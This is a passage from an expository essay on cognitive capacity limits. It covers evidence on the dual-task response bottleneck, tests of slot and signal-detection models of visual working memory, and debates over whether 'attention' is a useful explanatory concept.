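| Second response harder to select (B2) | 350 | 500 | 400 |
| Second response slower to carry out (C2) | 350 | 500 | 400 |

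The oddest prediction concerns A2. If the second signal is harder to perceive, the second response should be slower at the long gap but not at the short one. At the short gap the person has 100 milliseconds to spare while waiting to select a response, and can use 50 of them on perception for free. (An extra 150 milliseconds of perception would use up the spare time and add 50 to RT2.)

"Capacity was exceeded" predicts none of this. It is consistent with a slower second response at the short gap, but it doesn't predict how much slower, or explain why a delay in selecting a response should matter when an equal delay in perceiving a signal doesn't. If anything, resource theory suggests that a signal that is harder to perceive should hurt performance more when the tasks overlap, not less.

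The model's six stage durations are free parameters that nobody can observe directly, but the model can still fail because the pattern in the table doesn't depend on their exact values. The pattern holds as long as the second task has to wait at the short gap but not at the long one, and the wait leaves more spare time than the experimenter's change uses up.

### Testing the bottleneck

A test needs a change that affects one known stage. In an experiment by McCann and Johnston that Pashler describes, the second signal was a shape, and people pressed a key that depended on its size. The keys were in order of size for some people and in a scrambled order for others. Scrambling makes it harder to choose a key but no harder to see the shape. It slowed the second response by about 60 milliseconds at both short and long gaps, as the model predicts for B2. In several experiments, making the second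 signal fainter had a smaller effect at short gaps than at long ones, as the model predicts for A2.

Faintness may slow only the earliest part of perception, so these experiments don't show whether recognising an object also has to wait. Pashler tested this by measuring accuracy instead of speed. People responded quickly to a tone while looking for a green T among green Os and red Ts. The letters appeared only briefly before a pattern replaced them, so anyone who had to deal with the tone first would have missed them. People were almost as accurate as when the two tasks were far apart in time.

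For C1, the results are close but not perfect. Pashler and Christian had people respond to the first signal with either one keypress or three. In one experiment, three keypresses took 489 milliseconds longer to finish than one. This should not have delayed the second response, which was spoken, but it did so by 64 milliseconds. Pashler suggests that people sometimes had to correct the sequence and used the bottleneck again to do it. If so, most of that delay should come from a small number of trials.

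Pashler tested whether people can't choose two responses at once because they can't keep two sets of instructions ready. He used a single set of instructions for a run of ten letters, and sometimes let people see the next letter before they had responded to the current one. This preview made them faster. It also removed the delay caused by making the letters harder to see, but not the delay caused by making the responses harder to choose. People still seemed to choose one response at a time, even with only one set of instructions.

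Preparing for two tasks causes some delay of its own. Even at long gaps, people respond more slowly to both signals than when they have only one task to prepare for. Pashler therefore recommends comparing short gaps with long ones rather than comparing two tasks with one. Some of the 815 milliseconds that Navon and Miller couldn't explain may come from this delay.

Psychologists have added more processes to the bottleneck since Welford. Carrier and Pashler found that recalling a word from a memorised pair also has to wait, and other experiments have added mentally rotating a letter and comparing two boxes of nearly equal width. In each case, the evidence was that making the process harder added the same delay at every gap. This is a reasonable way to find out what the bottleneck includes. But if psychologists include every process that behaves like B2 and exclude every process that behaves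 like A2, those results can't also count as successful predictions. The theory has to make further predictions. For example, if mental rotation is part of the bottleneck, it should have to wait after any first task that requires a choice, whether the signal is a tone, a light or a touch.

### What practice changes

If the limit is built into the mind, practice shouldn't let people choose two responses at once. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, tested this with a small group of students. The students said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show the position of a letter O. The tone and the letter came together. The students could respond in either order and earned bonuses for speed on both tasks.

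When the students first combined the tasks, they spoke 121 milliseconds later than in blocks with only the tone, and pressed the key 46 milliseconds later than in blocks with only the letter. Three sessions later, when they had done each task 2,064 times, the delays had fallen to 11 and 4 milliseconds, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This result alone doesn't refute the bottleneck. If the signals arrive at the same time, the second task waits only if A1 + B1 is greater than A2. By the last session, the students needed 279 milliseconds to press a key and 445 to name a tone when they did each task alone. They may have chosen the key before identifying the tone, in which case the two choices would not have overlapped.

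Schumacher and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran two more experiments. In the first, the same students heard the tone 50 to 1,000 milliseconds before they saw the letter, and had to speak before pressing the key. The delay returned at short gaps, and errors on the key task rose from 2.6 to 12 per cent. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that people can postpone a task to follow instructions, so a delay doesn't prove a fixed bottleneck. That is true, but a fixed bottleneck would also cause a delay here, because the tone came first.

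The last experiment is stronger. Eleven new students had a harder key task, with four positions and a scrambled set of keys. By the sixth session, each task took just under 470 milliseconds alone, so one choice was less likely to always be over before the other began. On average, combining the tasks still added 96 milliseconds to the spoken responses and 56 to the keypresses, but five of the eleven students showed almost no delay.

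A defender of the bottleneck can reply that practice made the choices very quick. If choosing a key takes only 20 milliseconds, the other task never has to wait longer than that. This reply would explain nothing if a theorist chose the 20 milliseconds only to match the small delay. But an experimenter can test it by scrambling the keys again, so that choosing takes longer. The delay should then come back whenever the two choices overlap, even if the students are as eager as before to do both at once.

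Speed alone probably doesn't explain what people learn. If it did, practising two tasks separately would help as much as practising them together. In *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, Schubert and Strobach compared the two kinds of practice over nine sessions. Afterwards, the delay on the second task was 59 per cent smaller for people who had practised the tasks together. They had learned something about combining the tasks, though perhaps only how to start the second choice promptly after the first.

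Schumacher and colleagues attribute the differences between their students to strategy. They say cautious students did the tasks one after the other, while daring students overlapped them. But they infer caution from the delay it is supposed to explain, so they need a separate measure of caution. They mention impulsiveness as a trait that might be related. They also report a correlation of 0.81 between a student's delay and how slowly that student did each task on its own. A bottleneck could explain this too, because people who take longer to choose a response would keep the other task waiting longer.

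### EPIC and the limits of a good fit

Two members of the team, David Meyer and David Kieras, had already built the theory that these experiments supported. *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) introduced it as executive-process interactive control (EPIC), a framework for computer models that simulate a person doing several tasks. Each model contains rules such as "if the tone is high, say 'three'". It can apply the rules for two tasks at the same moment, so any delay has another cause, such as both tasks needing the same hand or a beginner not yet having turned the instructions into rules. A separate set of executive rules may also hold one task back so that the responses come in the right order.

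Meyer and Kieras supported their claims by pointing to how well EPIC fits reaction times, including those from experiments on the refractory period. This evidence is open to Roberts and Pashler's objection about good fits. Byrne and Anderson's (2001) ACT-R/PM, another simulation of the mind, provides a clear example of the problem. It borrows EPIC's way of modelling the senses and movements, but its central part works essentially one step at a time. Byrne and Anderson report that it can also reproduce the refractory period effect, including subtle results that EPIC had explained. Since the two systems make opposite assumptions about the centre of the mind, fitting these results can't show which assumption is right.

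EPIC's executive rules can also hold back any task for any length of time, so EPIC can imitate a bottleneck. But EPIC rules out an unavoidable delay. The theory would be in doubt if well-practised people, with good reasons to overlap two tasks and no conflict between their eyes or hands, still had to delay one task whenever they needed to choose responses for both at once.

### Sharing instead of waiting

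The bottleneck model assumes that one task gets all of the capacity for choosing responses while the other gets none. Tombu and Jolicoeur proposed a central capacity sharing model, in which people can divide this capacity and make both choices at once, but more slowly. The strict bottleneck is the special case in which the first task gets all of the capacity, as *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* points out.

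Suppose the stages take as long as in the earlier example, the gap between signals is 50 milliseconds, and the tasks share capacity evenly whenever both need it. The first choice begins 100 milliseconds after the first signal and runs at full speed for 50 milliseconds, until the second choice is ready to begin. The first choice still needs 100 milliseconds of work, which takes 200 at half speed. The first response comes after 100 + 50 + 200 + 100 = 450 milliseconds, instead of 350. During those 200 milliseconds, the second choice also completes 100 milliseconds' worth of work. It does the last 50 at full speed, and the second response comes 450 milliseconds after its signal, the same as with a strict bottleneck.

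| Prediction at a gap of 50 | Strict bottleneck | Even sharing |
|---|---|---|
| RT2 | 450 | 450 |
| RT2 if A2 is 50 longer | 450 | 450 |
| RT2 if B2 is 50 longer | 500 | 500 |
| RT1 | 350 | 450 |
| RT1 if A2 is 50 longer | 350 | 400 |
| RT1 if B1 is 50 longer | 400 | 550 |

The results in the first three rows, which made the bottleneck famous, don't distinguish the two models. Sharing moves capacity from the first task to the second, so the total work is finished at the same time either way. The models differ only in what they predict for the first response. If people share capacity, the first response should be slower when the gap between the signals is short. It should also be faster when the second signal is harder to see, because the second task then starts using capacity later.

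Most experiments couldn't detect this, because they told people to respond to the first signal as quickly as possible. Even people who can share capacity would follow that instruction by giving it all to the first task, and so behave as if there were a strict bottleneck. Pashler instead asked people to give two tasks equal capacity. If the two signals appear together and the stages take as long as before, both responses should come after 500 milliseconds with even sharing. With a bottleneck, one should come after 350 and the other after 500, in either order. Most people's responses followed the bottleneck pattern. Others gave both responses almost together, but the gap between them varied so little that Pashler thought they were holding back the first response to give the two as a pair. He accepted that one study couldn't rule out sharing.

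More recent evidence is mixed. In *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding* (2026), people had to choose responses while memorising words they heard. Both tasks suffered, and people chose their responses more slowly when the gap was short. The paper interprets this as sharing, which predicts mutual interference. But a strict bottleneck could also slow both tasks on average if people sometimes memorised the word first and sometimes chose the response first.

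Averages can hide such differences, so den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid averaging in *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*. They reanalysed scalp recordings of electrical activity from 24 people, who named a colour by pressing a key and then judged the pitch of a tone. The gap was either 300 or 1,200 milliseconds. At the long gap, where the tasks hardly overlapped, a statistical method found three events in each task. Den Otter and colleagues labelled them encoding, central and response, to match the stages in theories like Pashler's. They then trained a neural network to recognise the events and applied it to single trials at the short gap.

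The same events occurred at both gaps, but at the short gap their order varied from trial to trial, even in the same person, and the order predicted speed and accuracy. Den Otter and colleagues see this as a challenge to a static bottleneck. It is evidence against the assumption, made in many analyses of average times, that every trial unfolds in the same way. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people choose one response at a time, because a strict bottleneck still allows them to perceive the second signal before, during or after the first choice. The method also estimates when each event begins, not how long it lasts, so the order alone can't show that two central stages overlapped.

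### Trade-offs and good days

Naefgen and Gaschler (2022), in *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor*, suggest a different way to test for a shared resource, which is to measure the same person on two tasks many times. If the tasks compete for a fixed resource, the person should do worse at one when doing better at the other, so the scores should correlate negatively. If something like sleep or motivation affects both tasks, the scores should correlate positively. They call this second influence a common factor, because one task doesn't use it up at the expense of the other.

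The comparison has to be within one person. Naefgen and Gaschler point out that good typists are both faster and more accurate than bad ones, although a typist may make more errors when typing faster. Comparing different typists would hide this trade-off. They cite Brose and colleagues, who followed 101 young adults over 100 sessions. On days when people's working memory was worse than usual, their control of attention was worse too, which suggests a common factor.

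Naefgen and Gaschler say that their test works only if the total resource is roughly fixed. Some simple algebra shows why. Let T be the total on a given day and D the difference between the two tasks' shares. The tasks then get (T + D)/2 and (T − D)/2, and if performance rises in step with these amounts,

covariance = (variance of T − variance of D) / 4

The covariance has the same sign as the correlation. If the total capacity, T, never changes, the covariance is negative, as Naefgen and Gaschler expect. But if people are tired on some days and alert on others, and divide their capacity in much the same way each day, the covariance is positive, even though the two tasks compete for every unit. If the total and the division vary equally, the covariance is zero. A researcher using the test therefore needs separate evidence about T.

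The same caution applies to the bottleneck. Naefgen and Gaschler write that bottleneck theories can be taken to predict a negative correlation between performance on the two tasks. That makes sense if a person favours one task in some sessions and the other task in others. But Pashler derives a positive correlation between reaction times within a session where one task always goes first. If the person is slow to choose the first response, the second has to wait, so both reaction times go up. A common factor such as alertness would also produce a positive correlation, but there is no obvious reason for that correlation to depend on the gap. The bottleneck predicts a stronger correlation at shorter gaps, and Pashler reports that experimenters find this.

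*Functional reserve mitigates cognitive-motor dual-task costs in older adults*, a 2026 study of walking while doing a mental task, found almost no correlation between how much worse people did on each task when they combined the two (−0.024, not significantly different from zero). The paper accepts that this doesn't support rigid competition for a shared resource, but calls it more consistent with flexible allocation. Flexible allocation may be right, but we would also expect a correlation near zero if the tasks shared nothing. The study measured reserve separately, as the difference between a person's normal and fast walking speeds, and found that people with more reserve had smaller drops in performance on both tasks. That could reflect a larger supply to share, or simply better health. To tell these apart, a resource theorist would have to say beforehand when people will shift capacity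 from thinking to walking, for example when the floor becomes slippery, and how much worse their thinking should then become.

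## Does a good fit show that a memory model is right?

Working memory, the system that keeps information ready for use, can hold only a few new things at once. In a common test of this limit, a person briefly sees several coloured squares, then a blank screen. A single square then appears in one of the old positions, and the person has to say whether its colour has changed. People do well with two squares but make more mistakes as the number rises.

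The limit has four main explanations. Memory may have a fixed number of slots, perhaps three or four, so that people remember a square perfectly if it has a slot and remember nothing about the others. People may instead divide a continuous resource among all the squares, so that each extra square makes memory of the others less precise. According to decay theories, memories fade within seconds unless people keep renewing them, and people only have time to renew a few. Finally, the squares may interfere with one another, and people could then confuse or blend their colours even if nothing is in short supply. All four explanations predict more mistakes with more squares, so finding more mistakes isn't evidence for one over the others.

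### Testing the accounts on the same findings

In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (2016), Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues tested three accounts of the limit (decay, resources and interference) against the same 16 findings. They treated slots as a resource that comes in whole units. An account got full credit for a finding only if the finding followed from every theory of that kind they examined. It got less credit if explaining the finding required an extra assumption that only some of those theories include.

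The decay explanation did worst. When Tsubomi and colleagues tested people's memory for coloured squares with no delay, people did no better than after a one-second delay, although nothing had had time to fade. Decay could still explain this if visual memories fade extremely fast and people constantly refresh them. Supporters of decay have suggested that refreshing one item takes about 50 milliseconds. If people can hold only four items because they can't refresh a fifth in time, a memory must disappear within about 200 milliseconds. But people still remember some of what they have just seen after choosing a response to a simple signal, even though that choice occupies their attention for more than 200 milliseconds and so should have erased everything.

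Decay theory also made the wrong prediction for lists of letters. In experiments, people repeated irrelevant words aloud while doing another task that needed attention, which should have prevented them from renewing their memories. They still forgot no more over long delays than over short ones. The evidence on visual memories is more mixed, because some experiments found that they fade over an empty delay.

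A shared resource explains why people remember colours less well when they also have to remember spoken digits. It less easily explains why a list of digits and letters is easier to remember than an equally long list of digits alone. A theorist could propose separate resources for digits and letters, but Oberauer and colleagues objected that there is no obvious point at which to stop adding resources.

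Resource theories also struggle to explain why distraction harms memory. If a distracting task uses half of the resource but frees it before the memory test, memory should recover. A theorist can avoid this prediction by adding that a memory is lost for good if its share of the resource ever falls below some threshold. The theory then predicts that the difficulty of the distraction will matter but its length won't. As predicted, repeating one irrelevant word several times does no more harm than saying it once. But saying three different words does more harm than saying one.

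Interference predicts both results, because only a new word adds a new source of confusion. It also predicts the advantage of mixed lists, since people are less likely to confuse a digit with a letter than with another digit. But it doesn't explain why remembering spoken digits harms memory for colours, which seem to have nothing in common with them. An interference theorist can suggest a hidden overlap, for example that people represent both numbers and positions spatially, but needs evidence for it other than the harm itself.

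"Interference" can also cover mechanisms with opposite predictions. If a new item takes over features it shares with an old one, similar items should do the most damage. If the brain instead adds memories together, like words printed on top of each other, dissimilar items should distort each other more. A theorist who chose between these mechanisms after each experiment could explain either result. Oberauer and colleagues report a series of experiments that tested the two mechanisms against each other and supported only the second.

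By their count, interference predicted seven of the 16 findings and resources predicted five. The count depends partly on their judgement about which findings to include, which they expected other researchers to question. All four had also helped build SOB-CS, the interference model they used for many of the predictions. Their case against decay is stronger than the count, because a limit that appears without any delay is a problem for decay regardless of which other findings are included.

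They concluded that interference was the most promising single account, though they thought it might work better combined with a general resource. They also warned that all three accounts can become circular. For instance, a decay theorist can explain forgetting by saying that people had no chance to rehearse, and explain its absence by saying that they must have rehearsed. Asking people to rehearse aloud would provide separate evidence of rehearsal. An interference theorist can likewise have people rate how similar the items are before testing their memory.

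### Counting slots

The dispute between slots and a continuous resource looks easier to settle because both sides have exact equations. Suppose a person has K slots and sees N squares, with N at least as large as K. The tested square has a slot with probability K/N, and if it does, the person answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses "changed" with probability g.

The hit rate, H, is how often the person says "changed" when the colour really has changed. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often the person says it when the colour is the same. In the slot model,

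H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the guessing and leaves H − F = K/N, so

K = N(H − F)

If someone who sees six squares has a hit rate (H) of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.10, K is 6 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 3.6. K needn't be a whole number, since the person may fill three slots on some trials and four on others. If K stays the same with eight squares, H − F should be 3.6/8 = 0.45. The person's actual scores could differ from this, so the claim that K is fixed can be tested.

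Psychologists use K to compare groups, such as younger and older adults, and to study whether memory capacity is related to reading ability or intelligence. These uses depend on the slot model, because K removes the effect of guessing only if people guess as the model assumes.

### Straight lines and curves

The main rival to the slot model is signal detection theory, in which people always have some evidence about the tested square but the evidence is noisy. An unchanged square can feel slightly different from what the person remembers, and a changed one can feel the same. In the simplest version, the strength of this feeling follows a bell curve centred on 0 for unchanged squares and on d′ for changed ones, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The person says "changed" if the feeling is stronger than some criterion, c. Then

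H = Φ(d′ − c)

F = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Having more squares to remember reduces d′, because the memory of each one is less precise.

To tell the models apart, experimenters can make people more or less willing to say "changed", usually by varying how often changes occur. They then plot the hit rate H against the false-alarm rate F, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC). In the slot model, only the guessing rate g changes, so the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, H = F + K/N. In signal detection theory, the criterion moves and the points lie on a curve.

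The table continues the example with six squares. A d′ of 1.81 gives the same hit rate as 3.6 slots when the false-alarm rate is 0.10.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate with 3.6 slots | Hit rate with d′ = 1.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Rouder, Morey and colleagues (2008), in *An assessment of fixed-capacity models of visual working memory*, ran this test with 23 people. The displays had two, five or eight squares, and the colour changed on 30, 50 or 70 per cent of trials. The plots were straight lines with a slope of 1.0, which Rouder and colleagues took as a clear sign that people remember each square either completely or not at all.

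### What the straight lines left open

This result looks much better than the usual good fit, because the slot model rules out a curve and the experimenters didn't find one. But by Roberts and Pashler's standard, the data also have to be precise enough to reveal a curve if there is one.

In the example above, the two models hardly differ for false-alarm rates between 0.10 and 0.30. The largest difference there is about 0.03. In the 2008 experiment, each person did 540 trials. If these were spread evenly over the nine conditions, there were 60 in each, and in the condition where half the trials had a change, only 30 could produce a hit. If the true hit rate is 0.80, the standard error of one person's measured rate is

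√(0.80 × 0.20 / 30) ≈ 0.07

This is more than twice the difference between the models. Averaging over 23 people reduces the error to about 0.015, but detecting a curve requires comparing the middle point with the points on either side, which also contain errors. If people's false-alarm rates stay within this range, a curve can easily look like a straight line.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024), who described assumptions about measurement as a protective belt, chose this experiment as their case study in *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*. They reanalysed it along with replications that Donkin and colleagues published in 2014. Their fits of the original data show that a close fit can be weak evidence that a model is right.

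The slot model needed one adjustment to fit those data. Someone with more than two slots should never make a mistake with two squares, but people do. Rouder and colleagues therefore assumed that people sometimes don't pay attention and guess. With average estimates of 3.3 slots and attention on 85 per cent of trials, this version implies that the formula for K should give 1.7 with two squares and 2.8 with five or eight. When Robinson and colleagues fitted the slot model with a separate K for each number of squares, they got averages of 1.7 for two squares, 2.9 for five and 2.8 for eight.

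That seems impressive, but they also fitted a signal-detection model in which d′ falls smoothly as the number of squares rises:

d′ = 6.5 × N^(−0.83)

Like the slot model, the signal-detection model has five free parameters: two in its formula and one setting for each of the three frequencies of change. On a measure where lower numbers mean a closer fit, the slot model scored 207.5 and the signal-detection model 207.6. The two models disagree about whether a memory can be partly lost, but their fits to these data are too close to favor either one.

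### How the reanalysis reversed the conclusion

Robinson and colleagues first asked whether the original analysis could have detected a continuous resource if there had been one. They generated artificial data from each model, using the same number of trials as the real experiments and parameters estimated from the real participants. Then they fitted both models to the artificial data and recorded how often the comparison picked the model that had generated it. This procedure, called model recovery, checks an auxiliary assumption that researchers often take for granted, that their method of comparison will pick the right model.

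The comparison used two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of misfit. AIC adds 2 points per parameter. BIC's penalty per parameter grows with the amount of data and is about 6.3 points for 540 trials. The signal-detection model in the original comparison had six free parameters, one more than the slot model, because it estimated d′ separately for each number of squares.

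| Experiment and score | Slot model wins when true | Signal-detection model wins when true |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 study, AIC | 80% | 62% |
| 2008 study, BIC | 97% | 26% |
| Donkin's second experiment, AIC | 92% | 90% |
| Donkin's second experiment, BIC | 99% | 69% |

With the 2008 data, BIC would usually favour the slot model even if people's memories were continuous. The signal-detection model fitted the real data slightly more closely on average, but BIC ranked it lower because of its extra parameter. AIC didn't clearly favour either model.

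Another auxiliary assumption in both earlier papers was that people's willingness to say "changed" depends on how often changes occur but not on how many squares there are. In the slot model, this means that people guess the same way however many squares there are. In signal detection theory, it makes sense only if people work out how likely a change is, taking into account that their memories are worse with eight squares than with two. They may instead respond to the strength of the feeling itself, in which case their bias can change with the number of squares. Neither possibility has much to do with whether memory is continuous, but the original comparison allowed only the first.

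Robinson and colleagues therefore tested four versions of each model, with and without restrictions on how capacity and bias change with the number of squares. This let them compare each slot model with a signal-detection model that had the same number of parameters. Neither kind of model performed better in the 2008 study or in Donkin's first experiment. Donkin's experiment had 97 participants, but the larger sample didn't help because the design was almost the same and the conditions still couldn't separate the models' predictions.

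Donkin's second experiment was more informative. It had only 20 participants, but each did 2,400 trials with five frequencies of change, so the points covered more of the curve. No version of the slot model beat its signal-detection counterpart, but two versions of the signal-detection model beat theirs. Both let people's bias vary with the number of squares, which the earlier papers hadn't tried.

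The best signal-detection model also had a lower average AIC (1,507) than every version of the slot model (1,512 to 1,518). Two of the simpler slot models did better on BIC. But in simulations where the signal-detection model was the true one, it did better on BIC than those two only 2 or 3 per cent of the time, so the BIC result is weak evidence for the slot models.

This is good evidence against all-or-none memory in this task, but the reversal is less dramatic than it first seems. The 2008 data don't support either conclusion, and the evidence for a continuous resource comes mostly from 20 people and depends on using AIC to compare the models. Donkin and colleagues had called their results a "rather mixed message", and their third experiment, in which 44 people always saw the same number of squares, had already supported signal detection.

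Other methods also give some support to continuous memories. Robinson and colleagues cite studies that plot people's confidence instead of varying how often changes occur, and a 2022 test by Winiger and colleagues that doesn't rely on the shape of a curve. The bell curve is an auxiliary assumption, so if it had failed, a theorist could have kept the continuous resource and tried a different distribution.

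If memory is continuous, K can depend on caution as well as memory. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1.81 becomes more reluctant to say "changed", and their false-alarm rate drops from 0.10 to 0.02. Their hit rate falls from 0.70 to 0.40 (see the earlier table), and K falls from 3.6 to 2.3, although they remember the squares just as well. A psychologist who found a lower K in older people would need to check that they weren't simply more cautious.

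A precise model can therefore mislead even when its prediction could fail and skilled modellers test it. The slot model predicted a straight line, but the experiment couldn't show whether that prediction was true. The model's precision may even have made the mistake harder to notice, since an exact equation that matches the data looks like strong evidence. Robinson and colleagues mention a study by Starns and colleagues in which memory researchers analysed the same data without knowing how the conditions differed. Only slightly more than half reliably drew the right conclusions.

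### Guesses and imprecise memories

A curved plot is evidence against all-or-none memory, but not against every kind of slot, because a slot could hold an imprecise memory. The mixture model, which Zhang and Luck introduced to studies of visual memory in 2008, is based on this idea. They used it to explain a different task, in which people see several colours and then pick the one they remember from a colour wheel. The experimenter measures the error in degrees, from −180 to 180.

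According to the mixture model, some answers are pure guesses, which are equally likely to fall anywhere on the wheel. The rest come from noisy memories, which cluster around the true colour. The probability density of an error of e degrees is

p(e) = m × b(e) + (1 − m)/360

where m is the proportion of answers that come from memory and b is a bell-shaped curve around zero. With three slots and six colours, m is 3/6, so half of the answers should be guesses. With twelve colours, three-quarters should be.

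The mixture model can explain a large error as either a guess or an imprecise memory, which makes it more realistic than all-or-none slots but harder to test. A continuous model can also produce answers that look like guesses if some memories are so imprecise that they barely help. In the task with squares, the mixture model can produce a curve too, so the test that separates all-or-none slots from signal detection may not separate signal detection from slots that hold imprecise memories. Robinson and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to mixture models. They also point out that a psychologist who believes in a mixture model has no good reason to use K, since K assumes that memories are perfect.

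Imprecise slots could explain the straight lines. When a red square turns blue, even a rough memory of red is enough to notice, so people may seem to have either a perfect memory or none. If this is right, the line should bend when the changes are smaller and stay nearly straight when they are large. Robinson and colleagues report that other experiments with large changes have not consistently supported the second prediction. On an undated web page, Donkin's laboratory at UNSW nevertheless says its change-detection evidence points towards discrete storage. Part of that evidence comes from models of how long people take to respond, which make predictions that can't be tested with hits and false alarms alone.

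## Should limited capacity be kept as a framework or replaced?

The arguments over bottlenecks and memory slots are about what kind of limit people have. A more radical view is that psychologists blame a limit for too many things. The vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz banned the word "attention" in her laboratory for a year, and also encouraged her group to be dissatisfied with explanations that relied on "available resources" without suggesting what the resources were. In *Visual Attention in Crisis*, she concludes that many effects don't require limited attention, but some still seem to require a limit of some kind.

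### Limited attention or poor peripheral vision?

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Further out, clutter makes things hard to identify, an effect vision scientists call crowding. A letter in the corner of your eye may be easy to read on its own but unreadable between two others. Rosenholtz thinks this happens because the brain summarises each patch of peripheral vision with a set of statistics. The summary of a patch of letters might record that it contains vertical and horizontal strokes, but not which strokes belong together.

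People quickly find a tilted line among upright ones, but they are slow to find a T among Ls. In 1980, Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade concluded that people need attention to combine features into objects. Rosenholtz argues instead that a T among Ls is hard to find because the visual system summarizes a patch with a T in much the same way as a patch without one. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* also uses a computer model with limited early vision, eye movements and task strategies to explain simple searches without assuming shifts of attention.

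Peripheral vision may also explain why two methods of identifying tasks that need attention disagree. People can recognise a scene at the edge of their vision while doing another task in the centre, which suggests that recognising scenes doesn't need attention. But searching for one scene among many is hard, which suggests that it does. Rosenholtz points out that the search displays contain far more clutter than the displays with a single scene.

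She applies similar reasoning to an experiment that seems to show attention spreading through an object. A person looks at a cross in the middle of a screen that also shows two parallel bars. A cue marks one end of a bar, and a target appears shortly afterwards, usually at the cue but sometimes at the other end of the same bar or at an equally distant point on the other bar. When the target appears away from the cue, people respond about 10 to 20 milliseconds faster if it is on the same bar than if it is on the other one. Psychologists have taken this as evidence that attention spreads from the cue to the rest of the bar.

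Rosenholtz suggests that people sometimes look towards the cue instead of at the cross. They have good reason to, since in some experiments the target appears there 75 to 80 per cent of the time. Only blank space separates the cue from the far end of the same bar, but the edges of both bars lie between the cue and a target on the other bar. Crowding from those edges could slow people's response to that target. This would also explain why the same-bar advantage is larger for horizontal bars, because peripheral vision is better to the side than above or below. When Chen and colleagues put the cue and target on a single object, people did better if the part between them was simple.

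Most of these experiments didn't record eye movements, so we don't know how often people looked away from the cross. If they looked away on one trial in ten, crowding would have to slow responses by 100 milliseconds on those trials to produce an average difference of 10 milliseconds. An experimenter could track people's eyes and discard those trials. If the advantage stayed the same size, Rosenholtz's explanation would be wrong.

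Some effects would occur even in an ideal observer, which has unlimited capacity and makes the best possible use of its information. For example, people search more accurately if a cue tells them which items might be the target. Suppose each non-target item has a 5 per cent chance of looking like the target. With eight of these items, the chance that at least one will cause a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. If a cue rules out six of them, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The cue would help even if the person could process an unlimited number of items, because it lets them ignore six possible sources of error.

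### A limit on complexity

Other effects remain. People often do worse at two tasks than at one, although an observer with unlimited capacity could do both just as well. People can track only a few moving objects at once, and can't follow every curve in a tangle simultaneously. They also miss unexpected things while they are busy. Peripheral vision probably can't explain these misses in the classic experiments, because the main task encouraged people to look at the centre of the screen and they could often see the extra object once they knew to expect it.

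To explain these effects, Rosenholtz proposes that all perception results from performing a task, and that people can only perform tasks up to a certain complexity. She thinks of a task as drawing a boundary between possibilities. Telling chairs from rabbits needs only a simple boundary. Telling coffee tables from dining tables may also need only a simple one, although people will make mistakes because some tables could be either. Making two yes-or-no judgements together needs a more complex boundary than making either alone, because there are four possible answers instead of two.

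This proposal isn't specific, a weakness Rosenholtz criticises in other theories. Complexity might be the number of neurons a task uses, the curvature of the boundary, or the number of straight pieces needed to approximate it, and these measures could rank the same tasks differently. The number of possible answers can't fully determine complexity, since people find some pairs of yes-or-no judgements much easier to combine than others. Rosenholtz suggests that important natural tasks, such as getting the gist of a scene, are simple because vision developed to make them so. But if the only evidence that a task is simple is that people can easily combine it with another, the explanation is circular.

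In a later reply to critics, she described how to avoid this. Researchers could choose a measure of complexity, apply it to a stand-in for human vision, such as a trained neural network, and check whether the pairs of tasks that people find hard to combine score higher than the pairs they find easy. They would also need to make sure that people put similar effort into each pair. If they chose the measure beforehand, the theory could fail this test. The idea is promising, but nobody can yet use it to predict how well a person will do.

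### The case for keeping attention

Thirty commentaries accompanied the article, and many defended attention. *In defense of attention* (Chapman, Addleman and Störmer, 2025) argues that decision boundaries can't account for the effects of attention on perception, such as an object appearing slightly higher in contrast when a person attends to it. This is a strong objection, because a limit on decisions doesn't obviously change how things look. Rosenholtz had already accepted that these effects may have a different cause, perhaps mental imagery. If so, her single limit doesn't explain everything psychologists want a theory of attention to explain.

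Wolfe (2025), in *Attention and visual search*, agrees that researchers have used the word "attention" too freely, but argues that any plausible model of visual search must include selective attention. She replied that she agreed in a sense, because searches can run into task limits, but wasn't sure what he meant by "selective attention". Almost every model of search includes it if the term covers choosing where to look next, but some models do without it if it means a mental spotlight that moves while the eyes stay still.

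Ma, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is still a productive framework*, warn that dismissing attention would leave a conceptual void. They also call attention essential because it is "a resource-limited process", which assumes what is in dispute. They make a better challenge when they ask how much of the variation in people's performance peripheral vision explains. Rosenholtz answers that it accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across ten search conditions in one study, and that in another her model correctly predicted the results of five new pairs of conditions in advance. Other critics point to experiments whose results the model gets wrong. She replies that her case rests mainly on experiments in peripheral vision, whose results would still need explaining if the model failed.

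Denison (2025), in *Is attention a theory?*, objects that attention is a concept like memory or emotion, which covers many phenomena with different mechanisms, and not a theory. Kristjánsson and Chetverikov (2025), in *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously*, likewise think that a loose concept has served researchers well and that a single definition can mislead them. Hommel (2019) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the variety of mechanisms and recommends that scientists stop using "attention" as the name of a specific system.

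If "attention" only names a topic, it doesn't need to be testable, but it also can't explain why a driver failed to notice a cyclist.

### Load without a shortage

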